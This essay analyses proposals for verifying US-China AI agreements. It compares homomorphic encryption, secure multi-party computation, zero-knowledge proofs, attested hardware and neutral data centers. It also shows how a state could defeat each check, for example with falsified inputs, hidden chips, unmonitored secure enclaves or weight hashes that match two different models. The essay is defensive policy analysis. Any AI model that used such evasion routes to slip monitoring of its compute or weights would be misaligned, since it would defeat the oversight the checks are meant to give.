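The trial showed that two organizations can agree on a test and run it in an attested chip, and that the method adds little computation. It didn't include an attempt to break the chip's security. Because GPT-2 was a stand-in, it also didn't test whether a company had submitted the model it actually deploys. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company might want to hide. Trask and colleagues add that large clusters of such chips could leak information through the timing of their communications, which a test on one chip would not reveal.

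The table compares the ways of obtaining integrity. With any of them, B still needs separate evidence that the inputs are real.

| Source of integrity | What it proves | To whom | Whom one must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags on encrypted data | The server computed correctly on the tagged data | Whoever holds the secret multiplier | Whoever tags the data, such as the meters | Low for sums | Suits the compute case, but not the test case |
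| Proofs about FHE | The server ran the agreed program on the encrypted data, with some permitted private input | The client, and in some designs anyone | The checking software and sometimes a setup | At least 30,000 times unchecked FHE in 2023 tests, less in newer designs | Prototypes with about 3,000 weights |
| MPC with malicious security | The result is correct for the inputs entered | The participants, and outsiders if there is a public record | One's own machine | About three to nine times semi-honest MPC in one test | Software exists, but tests used small models |
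| Zero-knowledge proofs | The committed weights produced this output, or these steps produced these weights | Anyone | The checking software and sometimes a setup | Hundreds to thousands of times the original work | Published tests go up to 13 billion parameters |
| Re-running samples | Probably only a small share of the record is false | States that trust the computer used | Those who guard that computer and the source of the hashes | A small fraction of the original work, plus storage | Some parts tested, complete systems only designed |
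| Neutral data center | The agreed program ran on the data supplied | States that inspect and guard it | Their own inspectors, guards and machines | Normal computation, plus construction and guards | Perhaps five years away with serious effort |
| Attested hardware | A genuine chip loaded the approved program | Anyone who trusts the maker's key | The maker and whoever has physical control of the chip | Less than 5% slower | On sale, and tried with GPT-2 |

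## What published AI verification proposals claim

Several recent policy papers on verifying AI agreements rely more on attested hardware, recorded evidence and inspections than on homomorphic encryption or secure multi-party computation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, mentions fully homomorphic encryption only to note that researchers seem to find trusted execution environments (TEEs) more practical for running models privately. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Some of these papers still confuse secrecy with proof, but they do so when they use general terms such as "privacy-preserving" or "zero-knowledge".

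Loose wording doesn't always mean a faulty design. A proposal may claim to offer proof in a sentence about privacy but describe the mechanism that provides it ten pages later. A reader can't tell whether that mechanism is missing without reading the whole proposal.

### The correct code and the correct data

In *AI Verification*, an article for the website Lawfare, Harack (2026) introduces privacy-preserving techniques as ways to compute on private data without revealing the data. He then writes that "B can be certain that the correct code was run against the correct data".

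Confidentiality means computing on data without revealing it. The sentence about B also includes promises of integrity (the correct code ran) and input authenticity (it ran on the correct data). Keeping data private does not by itself provide either.

The rest of the article describes a design that could provide them. For commercial models, Harack relies on confidential computing, the industry's name for running code in attested hardware. He warns that its makers did not design it to resist great powers, so for state secrets he proposes combining commitments with a neutral data center. Hardware produces commitments to the data from A's computations. Later, A brings the data to the neutral data center, which compares it with the commitments and runs the agreed checks.

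The comparison would reveal any changes A made to the data after committing to it, but not false data that A's software had committed to from the start. To establish that the inputs are authentic, B therefore needs recording hardware it has good reason to trust.

Harack cites the OpenMined trial as evidence that such verification is already possible and writes that the approach "could be applied at scale today". The trial supports the claim about the correct code but provides little evidence about the correct data, because it used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models. In the 2025 report behind the article, Harack and colleagues expect some agreements to need major investment in new verification infrastructure, and in the article Harack allows a few years for a more robust system.

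Harack also expects developers to be able to show that their models "will not lie to customers and regulators" in their written reasoning. A neutral data center could run a test for lying exactly as agreed, but no reliable test exists yet.

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong's article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, similarly claims that cryptography "can already prove to an outside party that something happened" while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. This description is closer to what a zero-knowledge proof does, because it includes both proof and secrecy.

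The word "happened" is too strong, because A could give an equally valid proof about a training example it had made up. Dong also calls for third-party tests and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. These could connect a proof to real events if someone other than the developer controls the recording.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory to study states racing toward artificial general intelligence. It recommends investing in verification technologies that "do not expose sensitive information". That phrase describes only confidentiality, and a technology could fit it without verifying anything. But the paper's examples, confidential computing and trusted hardware, can also provide evidence about the code that ran.

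RAND also argues that a state can't prove compliance if its AI industry is not transparent "even to itself". This can happen even if the government is honest. Suppose a company in A hides 10 of the country's 27 units from the government. The government then enters 17 in good faith, and even a perfect protocol between A and B returns a false total. RAND recommends compute registries, licensing and facility audits, which would help A's government learn the country's figures, but B would still need a reason to believe them.

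### "Zero-knowledge" without the proof

Scher and Thiergart suggest that one party could classify the work on another party's chips in a "zero-knowledge manner", which they explain as meaning that sensitive information does not leak. This explanation covers secrecy but leaves out soundness, which a zero-knowledge proof in cryptography also requires.

One proposed mechanism, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, with an enclosure that might destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work one party declared. The other party would believe the result because it trusted the processor and its enclosure, without needing a zero-knowledge proof. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

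They use the term again for an AI system that both states trust to examine each other's models. Such a system might read A's records, announce a verdict and reveal nothing else. This would keep the records secret, but nobody has shown that it would be sound. In the game with the colored balls, 20 rounds reduced a cheat's chance of success to about one in a million because the cheat had to guess again each round. Asking an AI system the same question 20 times doesn't give this protection, because a forged record that passes once may pass every time.

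MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report describes these AI methods as working "without leaking sensitive data". The phrase is clearer than "zero-knowledge", but it doesn't explain why B should believe the verdict.

Although their term is loose, Scher and Thiergart treat running the right model, keeping the test secure for both sides and making the test effective as separate problems in their design. They also favor protecting secrets without cryptography, by limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but have only a slow connection to the outside.

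Suppose that connection carries one megabyte per second. At four bytes per token, it could carry 250,000 tokens per second, enough to serve many users. But if the group were helping to train a model with 100 billion parameters, sending a single update at two bytes per parameter would take more than two days. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing A's code. A could get around the limit by compressing updates or sending them less often, and Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training would weaken many verification methods.

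### Privacy that depends on integrity

Gloria Z argues in a post that "you can't have privacy without integrity". A TEE protects data inside the chip, but the program running there can send that data elsewhere. In one of the post's examples, a user runs an AI assistant in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and confirms that the chip loaded the right program. That program sends every prompt to Anthropic's Claude model, which runs outside the TEE, so the prompts are not private from Anthropic. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the user also needed to know what the program does.

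This argument applies to trusted execution environments but not to every method of hiding data. With homomorphic encryption, B's questions stay secret even if A runs the wrong model on them.

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have published designs for TEE-based AI services that let customers check that the provider can't read their data. A customer's device requests an attestation and checks it before sending anything. Gloria Z points out that an auditor could use the same procedure to check that a service runs safety filters or logs its work. Treaty inspectors might then build on products that companies already have a commercial reason to make.

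According to the post, the inspectors must check that A's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the agreed policy, and that the declarations are complete. A genuine attestation can fail to establish any of these. In its audit of WhatsApp's design, the security firm Trail of Bits emphasized the danger of settings that affect a program's behavior but are missing from the hash that the chip signs.

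Gloria Z also warns that careless hashing can give two different models the same hash. Suppose a chip hashes the weights 2, 1, 3 and 5 as a plain list because A wants to hide the model's layout. Arranged in rows, the weights form the small layer used earlier, which turns the inputs 4 and 2 into 10 and 22. Arranged in columns, they turn the same inputs into 14 and 14. A could test one arrangement and deploy the other without changing the hash.

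Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem, but even chips that B trusted would leave a gap in completeness. The software that manages a machine can start a second protected environment with a different model and no monitoring. The two environments can't see each other, so every attestation B receives from the declared one is genuine. In the post's example, a data center has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If A secretly used 1% of that capacity, it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days. (The post rounds this to 100.)

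B could look for the missing 1% with the chips' performance counters, which record details of their activity. But researchers have used such counters to extract secrets from TEEs, so this check could weaken A's confidentiality. B could also have a chip run a quick calculation, without warning, using the weights it is supposed to hold. If the weights are not in its fast memory, the chip can't return the result in time.

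Other proposals also distinguish confidentiality from verifiability. In Baker and colleagues' framework, Provers try to demonstrate their compliance "perhaps falsely", so the definition allows for cheating. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists hardware attestation, whistleblower protections and audit trails that are hard to falsify. It also says that developers' reports do not replace outside verification.

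Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* applies structured transparency. The parties would choose a narrow set of claims to check and withhold everything else. They would combine the technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

| Proposal | Wording | Source of integrity | Source of input authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack | Merges privacy and proof | Attested hardware or a neutral data center | Commitments from hardware that B believes |
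| Dong | Merges a proof about data with a proof about events | Cryptographic proofs, tests by third parties | Tamper-evident records |
| RAND | Describes the tools by what they hide | Confidential computing, trusted hardware | Registries and facility audits |
| Scher and Thiergart | Separates the tasks but uses "zero-knowledge" for secrecy | TEEs, secure processors, re-running | The same code and weights in test and deployment |
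| Gloria Z | Separates them | Attested and reviewed code, re-running | Hashes of the weights, checks on declarations |
| Baker and colleagues | Separates them | Re-running on secured computers | Chip certificates, network taps |
| United Nations | Describes the tools by what they show | Hardware attestation | Audit trails, whistleblowers |

None of these proposals treats hidden data as sufficient evidence of compliance, so none belongs with those that leave verification unaddressed. The 2023 paper by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues comes closer to that group because it lists homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation under input privacy and names no tool for output verification, but it does state that output verification is needed.

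### The US-China talks

Governments are not yet choosing between such designs in official talks. On 26 September, *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the channel nor the exchange of practices requires one country to prove anything to the other.

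After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article mentions no way to check this.

Secret computation would be of limited help. A could keep a log in which an officer signs every military order, then prove to B in zero knowledge that all the signatures are valid, without revealing anything about the orders. But A could leave some orders out of the log or give the officer's signing key to a computer, and the proof would still be valid.

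Five days after the meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how to turn AI governance goals into concrete claims that others can check, and divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. These names are more useful to a negotiator than "privacy-enhancing" because they indicate where the evidence comes from. The paper calls for further research and testing to find arrangements that both countries would accept.

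### What a negotiator might wrongly buy

Loose wording has a reasonable defense. Policy readers need short statements, and some versions of MPC do withstand cheating, so a writer who promises an honest computation is promising something achievable.

But suppose B's negotiator takes such a promise literally and accepts a clause that says, "State A shall report its total compute by privacy-preserving computation." A can use a semi-honest protocol, subtract 10 from its share and report 17 instead of 27. If B's lawyers add "secure against malicious parties", A can no longer do this, but it can enter 5, 6 and 6. If they also require trusted meters, A can move 10 units of work to a fourth site. B still sees a total of 17 after each amendment, although each makes the inspection more expensive or more intrusive.

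Harack presents privacy-preserving computation as a great improvement over inspections in which people look at sensitive material. A negotiator who thinks it replaces inspectors might also trade away B's right to visit A's data centers. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. B would then lose a method it could use now and gain one that, on its own, can't show whether a reported 17 is true.

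The mistake could also lead B to relax restrictions too soon. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Inspectors and satellites would do much of the checking, and better verification tools would later let the data centers restart. If B mistook a secrecy tool for a verification tool, it might agree to a restart while A could still cheat undetected.

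Overstated claims can also hurt sound proposals. Gloria Z describes people who see promise in TEEs but fear seeming naive about security, so they repeat that SGX, an early TEE from Intel, is broken. A reader who learns that privacy doesn't guarantee integrity might be just as quick to dismiss Harack's whole design, even though its commitments and neutral data center address that problem.

A short statement can also be accurate. "B can check the computation, provided it trusts the hardware that recorded the data" is shorter than Harack's sentence about the correct code and data, and the negotiator can tell from it what to inspect.

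### Questions for any proposal

A reader can find most gaps by asking six questions.

1. What will the Verifier learn, and could anyone learn more?
2. Who runs the computation, and what would expose a false result?
3. Who records the inputs, and could the Prover falsify them first?
4. Which machines, models or jobs could be missing from the record?
5. Whom does each side have to trust, and what happens if an adversary bribes or hacks them?
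6. What happens if the Prover refuses to finish?

Harack suggests that one state (A) could use his design to show another (B) that A's civilian computers do only civilian work. B would learn only the results of the agreed checks, as long as the neutral data center kept everything else inside. Both states would oversee the data center and could inspect its code, so A would find it hard to falsify a result there.

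The inputs are less certain. Harack writes that A's hardware would make commitments "in a way that is credible for the Verifier", but the article doesn't explain how. B should ask who built the hardware, whether B may take samples apart, and whether the hardware receives all the data or only what A's software passes to it. If A can compromise the hardware, the neutral data center will run its checks correctly but on false records.

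The article also doesn't explain how B would detect work on machines that produce no commitments. A could move a military project to unregistered chips and truthfully show that the registered ones did only civilian work. B would need a separate count of A's chips, for example from manufacturers' records and inspections.

Finally, A might refuse to bring its data to the neutral data center. Cankaya's design counts missing data as a failed check, and Harack's would need a similar rule. Otherwise A could break the treaty, let its hardware commit to an accurate record of the violation, and never open the commitments.
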